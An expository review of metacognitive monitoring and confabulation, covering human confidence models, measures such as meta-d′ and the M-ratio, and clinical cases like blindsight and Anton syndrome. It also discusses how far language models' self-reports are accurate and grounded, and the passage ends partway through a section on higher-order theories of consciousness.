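# Metacognitive monitoring and confabulation in human and machine self-knowledge

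## What it means to monitor one's own thinking

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student uses it when deciding to reread a page, as does a witness who says she is not certain she recognises a face. The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the word in 1976 (Larner, 2021, *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*), and psychologists and neurologists have since studied how people judge their own minds and how brain damage impairs this judgement. The subject now also includes language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because they too produce self-reports, which are statements about their own knowledge, reasons, confidence or internal state.

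Suppose two people answer the same quiz question and both say "I'm sure". One says it because a signal in her brain rises and falls with her chance of being right, and the signal is high. The other says it because the answer came to him easily. Ease is fair evidence much of the time, but a wrong answer can also come easily if he heard it on the radio that morning. Nobody could tell from their words which person was which, but over a hundred questions her certainty would match her correct answers more closely than his certainty would match his.

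### The object level and the meta level

Much of the research on monitoring starts from a scheme for human memory that Nelson and Narens proposed in *Metamemory* (1990), which splits cognition into two levels. The object level does the first-order work of perceiving, remembering, deciding or answering, and the meta level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone would give a system no information about the object level, just as speaking into a handset doesn't tell the speaker what is happening at the other end.

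Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, illustrates the scheme with a student preparing for an exam. The student reads, connects the text with what she already knows, fills gaps by inference and tries to memorise the result. Meanwhile, she monitors how well this is going and adjusts what she does. In Nelson and Narens's account, she sets a target for how well she must know each item, judges how well she knows it now, and studies until her judgement reaches the target, whether or not she actually knows the item that well.

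In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and a colleague, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall everything on the test, but they recalled 49%. Their control worked, since they stopped studying when they felt sure, but their monitoring was inaccurate. Nelson and Narens suggest one reason for such errors. Learners who judge an item right after studying it may recall it easily because it is still in short-term memory, whereas the test will draw on long-term memory. Their preliminary data indicated that judgements improve if learners wait a little before making them.

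The meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments exchange information, but neither is monitoring in this sense. Monitoring is also possible without control, as with a time traveller who may watch history but not interfere with it. "Monitor" therefore refers to a role, which any process fills if it represents how a first-order process in the same system is going. The process need not occur in a particular part of the brain, and it could be software.

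A higher-order thought is a thought that one is in some mental state, such as the thought that one is seeing red, as distinct from seeing red itself. A monitor may produce such thoughts, or it may produce only something much simpler, such as a single quantity that represents doubt. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, higher-order thoughts also make mental states conscious.

If monitoring is separate from the first-order process, each should be able to fail while the other works. Clinicians see both kinds of failure in memory clinics. Many people with Alzheimer's disease have anosognosia, unawareness of their own neurological deficit, and insist that their memory is fine. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* (Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi, 2016) reviews a study in which patients and their spouses predicted each other's scores on tests of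 memory and verbal fluency. The patients overestimated themselves but judged their spouses correctly. Both patients and spouses also overestimated a fictional patient with moderate impairment, so the study leaves open whether only the patients' monitoring of themselves had failed. The patients lowered their estimates of themselves after taking the tests, so some monitoring had survived.

Functional cognitive disorder shows the opposite pattern. People with this diagnosis complain of a failing memory and often describe the lapses in detail, but do relatively well on memory tests. Larner explains the condition by combining Nelson and Narens's scheme with a list of faults that the neurologist Kenneth Heilman drew up for anosognosia: the monitor may be damaged, receive no feedback, receive false feedback, or have the wrong setting. Larner thinks a wrong setting is the most likely fault in functional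 cognitive disorder. He reaches this conclusion largely by elimination, since no scan has yet shown damage to a monitor in these patients, and he admits that the proposal lacks a mechanism.

### Accurate, grounded and fluent reports

Researchers learn about a person's monitoring mostly by asking, so they have to decide how far to believe the answer. Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer took what he saw through it as the truth, but a student of optics examines the telescope itself to find out where its image is accurate and where it is distorted. Nelson and Narens proposed examining self-reports as the student of optics examines the telescope, treating them as data that need explaining.

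An examination of self-monitoring has to distinguish three properties of a self-report. A report is accurate if it describes a state correctly. It is grounded if that state caused the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. It is fluent if it is well formed, plausible and free of hesitation.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of itself as introspective only if it is both accurate and grounded. Lindsey's example of a description that is accurate but not grounded is a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model". Such models do use the network design called a transformer, but the model says so because it was trained to, not because it inspected its own architecture. A network of another design, given the same training, would presumably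 say the same thing and be wrong. People often make reports of this sort too. Someone who says that her heart is on the left is almost certainly right, but she learned it from a schoolbook. One of the rare people whose organs are reversed would say the same until a doctor told him otherwise.

A report can also be grounded but inaccurate. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy is always wrong, but its reading still depends on the weight of the person standing on it. An owner who knows about the error can correct for it. An accurate but ungrounded report cannot be corrected this way, because it stays the same when the facts change. Checking reports against the truth in ordinary cases cannot establish grounding, because an ungrounded report may be accurate in those cases too. The direct test is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey does this with language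 models by adding a known pattern to their activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

Fluency is not evidence of accuracy or grounding. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had brought a friend to the neurology department and that the neurologist had noticed MG had problems too. There was no such friend, but the radiologist did not know MG's circumstances and had no reason to suspect anything. Language models present the same difficulty more generally. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output sounds plausible, whether it is right or wrong.

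### Three uses of "confabulation"

MG's story is a confabulation in the oldest sense of the word. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the clinical idea to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia, and to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dreamlike inventions from "confabulations of embarrassment" that cover a gap in memory. Clinicians now distinguish spontaneous confabulations from those that a question provokes. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines confabulations as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with the patient's history and present situation. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. Asked how he had four children, he answered that they were adopted. This was also false, but Henry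 was not lying; he was making sense of his earlier false claim.

Psychologists and philosophers also apply the word "confabulation" to healthy people who invent reasons. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to take the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by qualities such as softness or colour. Bortolotti points out that such people know what they chose but lack access to the cause of the choice, and supply a likely one.

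The third use, in AI, is unsettled. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for any false content that a generative system presents with confidence. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* narrows the word to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite case, a confident error that persists through every rephrasing and change of settings they try. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer only some of the time. A method that detects confabulations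 in one of these last two senses may therefore entirely miss those in the other.

From here on, a confabulation is a false or ungrounded account given without intent to deceive or awareness that it is made up. The term applies to the accounts given by Henry and the shoppers, and to any such account a language model gives of its own knowledge or reasoning. A model's wrong answer about a drug is a failure of the first-order process, and this report calls it an error.

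Because the definition above includes the words "or ungrounded", a confabulation can be true. Bortolotti also rejects the requirement that confabulations be false, since it would exclude a patient who guessed his way to the truth. Her test is whether the speaker has the relevant evidence. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects that some genuine memories are poorly justified and some confabulations well justified, and instead identifies confabulation by a missing causal link. Grounding, as defined above, is also causal. A shopper who named the real cause of her choice only because it sounded likely would still be confabulating.

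### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the easiest self-report to check, because every answer is either right or wrong. It can be judged in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

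Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. System B gives each right answer 99% and each wrong one 90%. It is overconfident, averaging 96.3% when only 70% of its answers are right, but its discrimination is perfect. Anyone who knew this pattern could accept the answers at 99%, reject those at 90%, and make no mistakes. But a user who saw a single answer at 90% and took the figure at face value would be badly misled, since every answer at that level is wrong.

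A score that combines calibration and discrimination can hide this. The Brier score, long used for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. System A scores 0.21 and System B about 0.243, so System B comes out worse even though it can identify every one of its mistakes. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, break the score into the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination, which they call resolution. For System A the sum is 0.21 + 0 − 0. For System B it is 0.21 + 0.243 − 0.21, and the penalty slightly outweighs the credit.

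The usual measure of discrimination alone is the area under the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory. Type-1 discrimination means telling states of the world apart, such as whether a light was on, and type-2 discrimination means telling one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. To draw the curve, an experimenter picks a confidence cut-off, then calculates the share of right answers at or above it (the hit rate) and the share of wrong answers at or above it (the false-alarm rate). Each cut-off gives one point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical, and the curve joins the points.

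The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. System A scores 0.5, which means that its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. System B scores 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A third system that was confident about 60 of its 70 right answers and 10 of its 30 wrong ones would score about 0.76.

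A general lean towards high or low confidence does not change the area, because only the order of the ratings matters. The area does depend on how hard the task is. A person who guesses blindly cannot know which guesses were lucky, so poor performance lowers the area even if the person's monitoring is sound. Fleming and Lau favour a related measure, meta-d′, which allows for performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found all of them valid but none perfect. Many still varied strongly with performance, and most gave inconsistent scores when the same people were tested again in another session.

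All these methods need a rating for every answer. Fleming and Lau note that if a clinician only asks a patient to rate his memory from one to ten, and he rates it too high, that single rating cannot show whether he is generally reluctant to admit weakness or really unaware of his lapses.

A high area also does not show that the reports are grounded. If a test mixes easy and hard questions, a system can score well above 0.5 by giving low confidence whenever a question looks hard. An outsider who saw only the questions could do as well, so such a score does not show privileged access, meaning information about itself that the system can use and an outsider with the same inputs cannot. Experimenters who study perception therefore often hold difficulty constant, so that what varies from trial to trial is mostly noise inside the subject.

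## Rating one's confidence in a simple visual decision

A person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some drift together to the left or right, while the others move at random. She presses a key to report which way she thinks the group drifted, then rates how sure she is. Psychologists can repeat this task thousands of times with the same person, they know the right answer on every trial, and they can set the difficulty by changing the share of dots that drift together. If they keep the difficulty constant, any tendency for her to be more confident when she is right must come mostly from something inside her, and theories of confidence differ over what that is.

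### Distance from the decision boundary

Signal detection theory represents the evidence on each trial as a single number. Suppose dots drifting right produce numbers centred on +1 and dots drifting left produce numbers centred on −1, both with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" if the number is above 0 and "left" if it is below, so 0 is the decision boundary. Noise puts the number on the wrong side of the boundary on 16% of trials, and she answers correctly on the other 84%.

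In the simplest theory, her confidence comes from the same number, and she is surer the farther it lies from the boundary. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this the first-order model and define confidence as the probability that the choice was correct, given the evidence. If the number is x, the odds that she chose correctly are e^(2|x|) to 1. A number of +0.05 could easily have come from either direction, so her confidence is 52.5%. It rises to 88% at +1 and 98% at +2.

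As the motion gets stronger, people typically become more confident in their right answers but less confident in their wrong ones. The first-order model explains this pattern without assuming that people detect their mistakes. Strong rightward motion seldom produces a negative number, and when it does, the number is usually close to 0, so confidence in the wrong answer is low. Fleming and Daw show that more elaborate models also produce the pattern, so finding it in an experiment doesn't favour any one of the models.

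The first-order model also fails because its confidence can never fall below 50%. In this model, a person chooses whichever direction the evidence makes more likely, so her confidence is lowest, at 50%, when the evidence favours neither. Yet people who make a mistake in a simple laboratory task often know it at once, without feedback. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal, called the error-related negativity, at about the time of the wrong response. Someone who thinks "that was wrong" puts the chance that she was right below 50%, which the model cannot represent because it derives both the choice and the confidence from a single number.

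### Evidence that arrives after the choice

The brain may still be processing the dots when the finger moves. Fleming and Daw's post-decision model therefore adds a later sample of evidence, Xnew, to the sample behind the choice, Xact:

Xconf = Xact + Xnew

Suppose the first sample is +0.3. She answers "right", with a 65% chance of being correct. Then a sample of −0.8 arrives, which brings the total to −0.5 and the chance that she was correct down to 27%. She has detected her error and can change her mind if the experiment allows it.

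In this model the monitor has all the evidence that went into the choice, plus some more, so the choice itself adds no information. This holds only if the monitor keeps all the early evidence. If that evidence fades, the choice becomes a clue to what it was, much as a person who has forgotten why she picked a restaurant may infer that it had good reviews. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which people first made a two-way judgement about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the direction more exactly. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had just chosen.

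Waiting for more evidence may also be too slow to explain the fastest error detection. Fleming and Daw think such fast detection suggests that evidence against a choice builds up in parallel with the choice itself.

### A second sample that judges the choice

Fleming and Daw's second-order model starts with two people. An actor watches the dots and presses a key. A rater watches the same dots, sees which key the actor pressed, and judges how likely the actor is to be right. She can't see the evidence in the actor's head, so she relies on her own impression of the dots, the key press, and some idea of how reliable each of these is. Fleming and Daw propose that a single brain performs the same calculation to judge its own decisions.

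Let d be the true direction, +1 for right and −1 for left. Xact is the sample behind the choice, and Xconf is the monitor's sample. Both come from one joint normal distribution:

(Xact, Xconf) ~ N(d, Σ)

The matrix Σ contains the variances of the two samples, σact² and σconf², and their covariance, ρσactσconf. The correlation ρ measures how much of their noise the samples share. The choice a depends only on the first sample:

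a = +1 if Xact > 0, and −1 otherwise

Confidence z is the probability that the choice matches the true direction, given what the monitor has:

z = P(d = a | Xconf, a, Σ)

If both directions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(d | Xconf, a, Σ) ∝ P(Xconf | d, Σ) × P(a | Xconf, d, Σ)

The first factor measures how well the monitor's sample fits each direction. The second is the probability that the actor would have made this choice if that were the direction. Since the monitor doesn't know Xact, it averages over the values that Xact might have had:

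P(a | Xconf, d, Σ) = ∫ P(a | Xact) P(Xact | Xconf, d, Σ) dXact

In the simplest case, the samples are independent (ρ = 0) and both have a standard deviation of 1. Choices are then correct 84% of the time, so if the person presses "right", the choice alone gives odds of 5.3 to 1 that the dots went right. If the monitor's sample is +1, it gives further odds of e², or 7.4 to 1, for right. Because the samples are independent, the odds multiply to about 39 to 1, a confidence of 97.5%. If the monitor's sample is −1, it gives odds of 7.4 to 1 against right, which reduces the combined odds to 0.72 to 1, a confidence of about 42%. Since this is below 50%, the system has detected its own probable error without external feedback.

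The table gives the chance that "right" was correct, first based on the monitor's sample alone and then based on both the sample and the choice. It gives both values for independent samples and for samples with a correlation of 0.6.

| Monitor's sample | Sample alone | With the choice, ρ = 0 | With the choice, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 88% | 97.5% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 69% |
| −1 | 12% | 42% | 34% |

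The middle row shows the difference from the first-order model most clearly. A monitor's sample of 0 contains no information about the dots, but confidence is still well above 50% because the monitor also uses the choice, which is usually right. The choice adds less information when the samples share noise, because it then repeats part of what is in the monitor's sample.

With independent samples, confidence in the answer "right" falls below 50% whenever the monitor's sample is below about −0.83. This flags 57% of errors and 3% of correct answers. With a correlation of 0.6 between the samples, it flags only about 30% of errors. If the two samples are identical, it flags none, and the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

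This has an odd consequence for privileged access. Fleming and Daw expect the two samples to correlate more strongly within one person than between two people. If so, a bystander with an equally clear view of the dots would catch more of a person's errors than she would herself, because the noise that misled her choice would be less likely to mislead the bystander. She could make up for this only if her monitoring sample were less noisy than the bystander's.

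The model's confidence also depends on the monitor's assumptions about its own noise, which may be wrong. Suppose the person in the example thinks that her choices are right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 84%. She now takes the odds that her choice is right to be 19 to 1 before considering the monitor's sample, and a sample of −1 leaves her 72% confident in an answer that is probably wrong. Her monitoring sample is as good as before, but her false belief about her ability outweighs it. Fleming and Daw suggest that loss of insight in neurological and psychiatric illness could come from such false beliefs, from a noisy monitoring sample, or from a monitoring sample that follows the first-order process too closely.

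Because the choice counts as evidence, the second-order model predicts that confidence ratings made after choosing will separate right from wrong answers better than ratings made before, and will be lower on average. Fleming and Daw found a test of this in a study by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. The ratings of people who decided first did separate right from wrong answers better. They were also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

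Later experiments have given mixed results. In the two experiments of *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, monitoring improved both times when people could take their own response into account, but average confidence fell only once. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020) states its result in its title, and that result fits neither prediction. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people's actions affect their confidence, but less safe to conclude that they do so in the way the model requires.

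### Ease and other cues

Besides evidence about which way the dots went, the monitor could use cues that merely tend to accompany right answers. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (2022) distinguishes observers who calculate the probability of being correct, those who go by the strength of their evidence, and those who rely on features of the stimulus that usually signal uncertainty. In the dot task, an observer of the third kind might feel surer when the dots are easy to see, even if their direction is unclear.

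The best-known cue is fluency, the feeling that a mental process is going easily. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, describes two examples. People expect to remember words better if they see them in large type, although type size makes almost no difference to recall. People with a richer picture of someone else are more confident when they predict that person's answers to a questionnaire, but no more accurate. Psychologists attribute both effects to fluency, but this is an inference, because the experiments varied the type size and the richness of the picture rather than fluency itself.

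A person's confidence rating is based on how easily she makes the decision. An experimenter who designs a task so that ease no longer goes with correctness can therefore make her confident and wrong without changing how she monitors her decisions.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The area under the type-2 curve rises when a task gets easier, so Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-d′. It builds on d′, the usual measure of how well someone tells two stimuli apart. To calculate d′, we take the distance between the centres of the two distributions of evidence, in standard deviations. In the dot example, the distributions centre on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2.

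Meta-d′ expresses the quality of the confidence ratings in the same unit as d′. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* defines it as the d′ that an observer with optimal metacognition and the same bias towards one response would need to produce the observed ratings. This optimal observer is the first-order model, which loses no information between choice and confidence. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′.

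Suppose one person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, while another does a harder version of the task with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9. The first person's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better in absolute terms. But her M-ratio is 0.7 and the second person's is 0.9, so the second person makes better use of her evidence. The M-ratio is meant to correct for task performance, so that researchers can compare monitoring between people, or groups of patients, who differ in how well they do the task.

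On the first-order model, the M-ratio cannot exceed 1, because confidence can't contain more information than the choice. Fleming and Daw nevertheless routinely find values above 1 in real data. Both the post-decision and the second-order model allow such values, because both let confidence draw on evidence that wasn't used in the choice. An M-ratio above 1 doesn't prove that confidence drew on such evidence. Rahnev warns in his 2025 assessment of 17 measures that mixing easy and hard trials, or instability in a person's rating cut-offs, can also push the ratio away from 1 in either direction.

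Rahnev tested whether the measures respond to the quality of monitoring by deliberately corrupting some of the confidence ratings. He used data from 70 people who had each judged, in 3,000 trials, whether a display contained more Xs or more Os. In a small share of trials, he lowered confidence by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. Average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

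He then used three datasets with varying difficulty, from 20, 466 and 484 people, to test how well the M-ratio corrects for performance. Between the hardest and the easiest conditions, uncorrected meta-d′ rose by an average effect size of 2.47, which is very large. The M-ratio fell by 0.18, so it removes most of the dependence and slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ works less well, with a fall of 0.58.

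Reliability is a more serious weakness. With at least 100 trials, scores from odd and even trials of the same session agreed closely for every measure. But across different days, which only one dataset allowed Rahnev to test, the M-ratio's reliability was only 0.42 with 400 trials and 0.16 with 50 (1 is perfect agreement). In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos had found lower reliability even within sessions, which Rahnev attributes to the mixture of conditions in the data Guggenmos used. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, with at least 400 trials per person for studies of individual differences. A short test on one day is therefore weak evidence of whether someone is generally good at monitoring herself.

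### Fitting the models to large datasets

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence*, compared 14 models by fitting each to people's choices and confidence ratings in three experiments. In the first, 59 people each completed 3,500 trials at one level of difficulty. In the second, 20 people each completed 2,800 trials with striped patches at three levels of contrast. In the third, 45 people each completed 1,600 trials with drifting dots at eight levels of difficulty.

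In the first two experiments, the best model based choice and confidence on the same evidence but added noise to the confidence rating alone. The noise is greater for ratings far from the decision boundary, so high confidence is less stable than low confidence. In the dot experiment, the best model based confidence only on evidence for the chosen direction. Shekhar and Rahnev then built a model that kept the extra noise but based confidence on a weighted sum of the evidence and the stimulus's visibility. It fitted better in all three experiments than the models it drew on and the model that ignores contrary evidence.

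The result favours a mixture of distance from the boundary and a cue. Fleming and Daw's second-order model was among the 14 and did not come first in any experiment. Shekhar and Rahnev believed that nobody had previously fitted this popular model to real data. But they chose experiments that varied only difficulty, which made the comparison fairer but kept it from testing the predicted effect of choosing before rating. They also left out response times, which excluded most theories of how evidence builds up over time.

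Such a comparison is only useful if the models make distinguishable predictions. Researchers check this by generating artificial data from each model and seeing whether the fitting procedure identifies the right one. It did so for most of the 14 models, but much less reliably when there was only one level of difficulty, as in the largest experiment. One model it could not reliably identify was the stochastic detection and retrieval model, which, like the second-order model, bases choice and confidence on separate but correlated samples. It applies fixed cut-offs to the confidence sample and makes no inference about the choice, so a higher correlation improves its monitoring but worsens the second-order model's. Fleming and Daw propose using this difference to test the two models against each other.

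Xue (2024) tested the assumption that people rate their confidence by calculating the probability that they are correct. Across three experiments and 16 models, models in which people place cut-offs directly on their sensory evidence fitted far better than models in which they calculate this probability. All three of Fleming and Daw's models define confidence as this probability, so the finding counts against them as descriptions of what people compute. It does not settle whether choice and confidence draw on separate samples, because a monitor could also apply cut-offs to its own sample.

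### Networks that learn to bet

Fleming and Daw's equations describe what a monitor would have to work out, but not a mechanism that could do it. They cite several candidate mechanisms, including the metacognitive networks of Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in which a second network learns to bet on the answers of a first. A bet is a convenient confidence rating because it requires no words and no concept of probability. A high bet wins more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong, so a network that learns from its winnings and losses comes to bet high when the first network is likely to be right.

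What such a bet shows about monitoring depends on the second network's input. If it receives only the questions, it can learn only what an outsider could, namely which kinds the first network tends to get wrong. If it also receives the first network's internal activity, it may learn to recognise the noise that leads to an error on a particular trial. Only then would it have something like the monitoring sample in the second-order model.

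Researchers now use both networks and bets for other purposes. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) study human confidence with neural networks in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*. They note that most traditional models can handle only two-way choices about simple stimuli. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asks language models to bet on their own answers.

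### Changing confidence while accuracy stays the same

Confidence and accuracy usually change together, as they would if confidence simply followed the evidence behind the choice. But well over 50 studies of perception in the past 15 years have found conditions that differ in confidence while accuracy is equal, or even lower where confidence is higher. Rahnev's review describes these exceptions as rare and often moderate in size.

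Most experiments that change confidence without changing accuracy make the whole stimulus stronger without making the answer any clearer. In one experiment by Odegaard and colleagues, some dots drifted left and others drifted right, and people judged which direction was stronger. Both streams were strong in one condition and weak in the other, with the difference between them set so that accuracy was equal. People were more confident when both streams were strong. Koizumi and colleagues found the same with overlaid striped patches. An observer who knew how reliable her evidence was in each condition and calculated her chance of being right would have been equally confident in both. The result could arise because people give too little weight to evidence against their choice, or because they take a vivid stimulus as a sign that they are right.

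The effect sometimes reverses. When people judged whether an array of coloured patches was on average more blue or more red, they were less confident about arrays with both a stronger average colour and more variation, even when their accuracy was the same. Spence and colleagues found a similar reversal with moving dots, and nobody has yet explained it. Experiments on attention also conflict. In some, paying attention to a stimulus raises accuracy more than confidence, while in others it raises confidence more.

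Adding more items can raise confidence in wrong answers. Baldassi and colleagues showed people between one and 16 striped patches, one tilted and the rest vertical, and asked which way the tilted one leaned. With more patches, people made more errors and were more confident in them. Noise makes each vertical patch look slightly tilted, and the more patches there are, the more likely one is to look strongly tilted the wrong way. On this explanation, people are correctly reading misleading evidence.

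Signals from the body and the motor system can also change confidence. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* cites a study by Sanchez and colleagues in which people became more confident when responding took more physical effort, although they were no more accurate. Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made a difficult visual judgement. Confidence rose when the stimulation matched the action the person took, and confidence in correct answers fell when it conflicted with that action, but accuracy did not change. This is the best evidence that people use information about their own actions when they judge whether they were right, as the second-order model proposes.

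Other interventions act closer to where the brain may compute confidence. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment in which monkeys judged moving dots and could opt out of a trial. Researchers silenced neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain whose activity had correlated with the monkeys' tendency to opt out. The monkeys then opted out more often but judged the dots as well as before. In humans, repeated magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex changed confidence in a visual task but not performance.

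A shift in average confidence could mean only that the person or monkey has become more cautious. Patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, however, had partly lost the ability to tell when they were wrong. Although they performed normally on a perceptual task, their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well.

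## Blindsight, denied blindness and higher-order theories of consciousness

Damage to the visual cortex can create an even wider gap between what people do and what they say than damage to the prefrontal cortex. People with blindsight can discriminate between visual stimuli that they say they don't see, while people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they see. Both conditions are natural test cases for higher-order theories of consciousness, according to which a person's mental state is conscious only if she represents herself as having it.

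### A patient who pointed at lights he did not see

A person who loses part of the primary visual cortex goes blind in the corresponding part of the visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may have been the first experimental study of blindsight, in which Weiskrantz and colleagues tested a patient with such damage, known as DB. They flashed a light and asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When he reached for it with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance, and again did better when they were larger.

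The experimenters had to ask for guesses because DB did not acknowledge seeing anything. Other patients use visual information they don't report seeing, even when nobody asks them to guess. *Unconscious knowledge* mentions some who walk around obstacles in a room. It also distinguishes type I blindsight, in which patients report no awareness, from type II, in which they report some awareness that is not visual.

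### A blind patient who said he could see

*Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* (Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues, 2021) describes JC, a 39-year-old man who lost his sight after bleeding around the brain and strokes in both occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. At home he tripped over furniture and told his wife "you have a mess here". He kept asking for the keys to his truck so he could drive to buy beer, and he became aggressive when his family confronted him.

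In an eye examination, JC could not tell light from dark and did not react when something seemed about to hit his face. His pupils still responded to light and his eyes moved normally. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* explains that pupil reflexes can survive in cortical blindness because the pathways at the front of the visual system are relatively intact.

Other problems complicate JC's case. He also had severe bleeding inside both eyes, which can impair sight by itself. He believed that he was dead and was too agitated for formal tests, but a bedside assessment found poor memory and a marked failure to recognise his own errors. Medication relieved his other symptoms but not his denial of blindness or his confabulations, so the denial was probably not just another delusion.

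According to *Facial blindsight*, another patient, A.M., could not detect a hand, a moving hand or a light anywhere in his visual field, but he denied any visual problem. When he heard someone nearby, he described the person as wearing red clothes and a green hat.

Blindness alone doesn't explain the denial, since most people with cortical blindness know that they are blind. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who had strokes in both occipital lobes and did not deny his poor sight. He developed Anton syndrome only after another stroke five years later. His condition before and after that stroke isn't fully comparable, because he could still perceive light after the first strokes. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that Anton syndrome requires a second injury, to a monitoring system, as some theories of denied paralysis also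 propose. JC had extensive damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes, which fits this suggestion, but one patient with so many injuries cannot establish it.

### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when one has a suitable higher-order thought that one is in it. When a woman looks at a red apple, her visual state represents the apple. This first-order state is unconscious on its own, and becomes conscious when she also has the thought, roughly, that she is seeing something red. A thought she reaches by conscious inference is not suitable. If a psychoanalyst persuades her that she resents her brother, for example, her resentment does not become conscious just because she now thinks she has it.

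*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the main arguments for higher-order theories. Its first premise is that anyone in a conscious mental state is aware of being in it. Its second is that being aware of something involves representing it. It concludes that a conscious state requires a representation of that state. Butlin and colleagues point out that both premises must be true in the same sense of "aware", one weak enough that we are aware of every conscious experience but strong enough that this awareness requires a representation. A critic can accept the first premise in some minimal sense of "aware" and reject the second in that sense.

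*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports a different objection. If the higher-order thought must itself be conscious, it needs another thought about it, and so on without end. If it is unconscious, it is unclear how it could make anything else conscious. Rosenthal accepts that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. In his view, a state is conscious simply when its owner is aware of it in the right way. An unconscious thought can make her aware of it, so the thought does not need to be conscious itself to make the state conscious.

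This theory explains blindsight easily. DB has first-order visual states, which guide his finger, but no higher-order thought that he is seeing a light. If the experimenter tells him how well he scored, he may conclude that he must be registering the light somehow. But he reaches that thought by inference, so his visual states remain unconscious.

Anton syndrome seems to be the reverse of blindsight, in that patients think they are seeing but have no sight for the thought to be about. If JC's thought is of the suitable kind, Rosenthal's theory implies that his experience is just as if he saw. A.M. may instead have formed a mental image of the person he heard and mistaken it for sight, in which case he had a first-order state, but not the kind he took it to be. Or either man may have had no visual experience at all and confabulated an answer when asked what he saw. The patients' reports fit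 all three explanations.

### When the thought has the wrong target, or none

Higher-order thoughts are representations, so they can be mistaken. Karen Neander objected that such a thought could misdescribe its target, for instance if someone's visual state represents green but she thinks she is seeing red. In a 2011 paper, Ned Block focused on thoughts that have no target at all. The table shows what follows if the thought alone determines what the experience is like, and what follows if experience also requires a matching first-order state.

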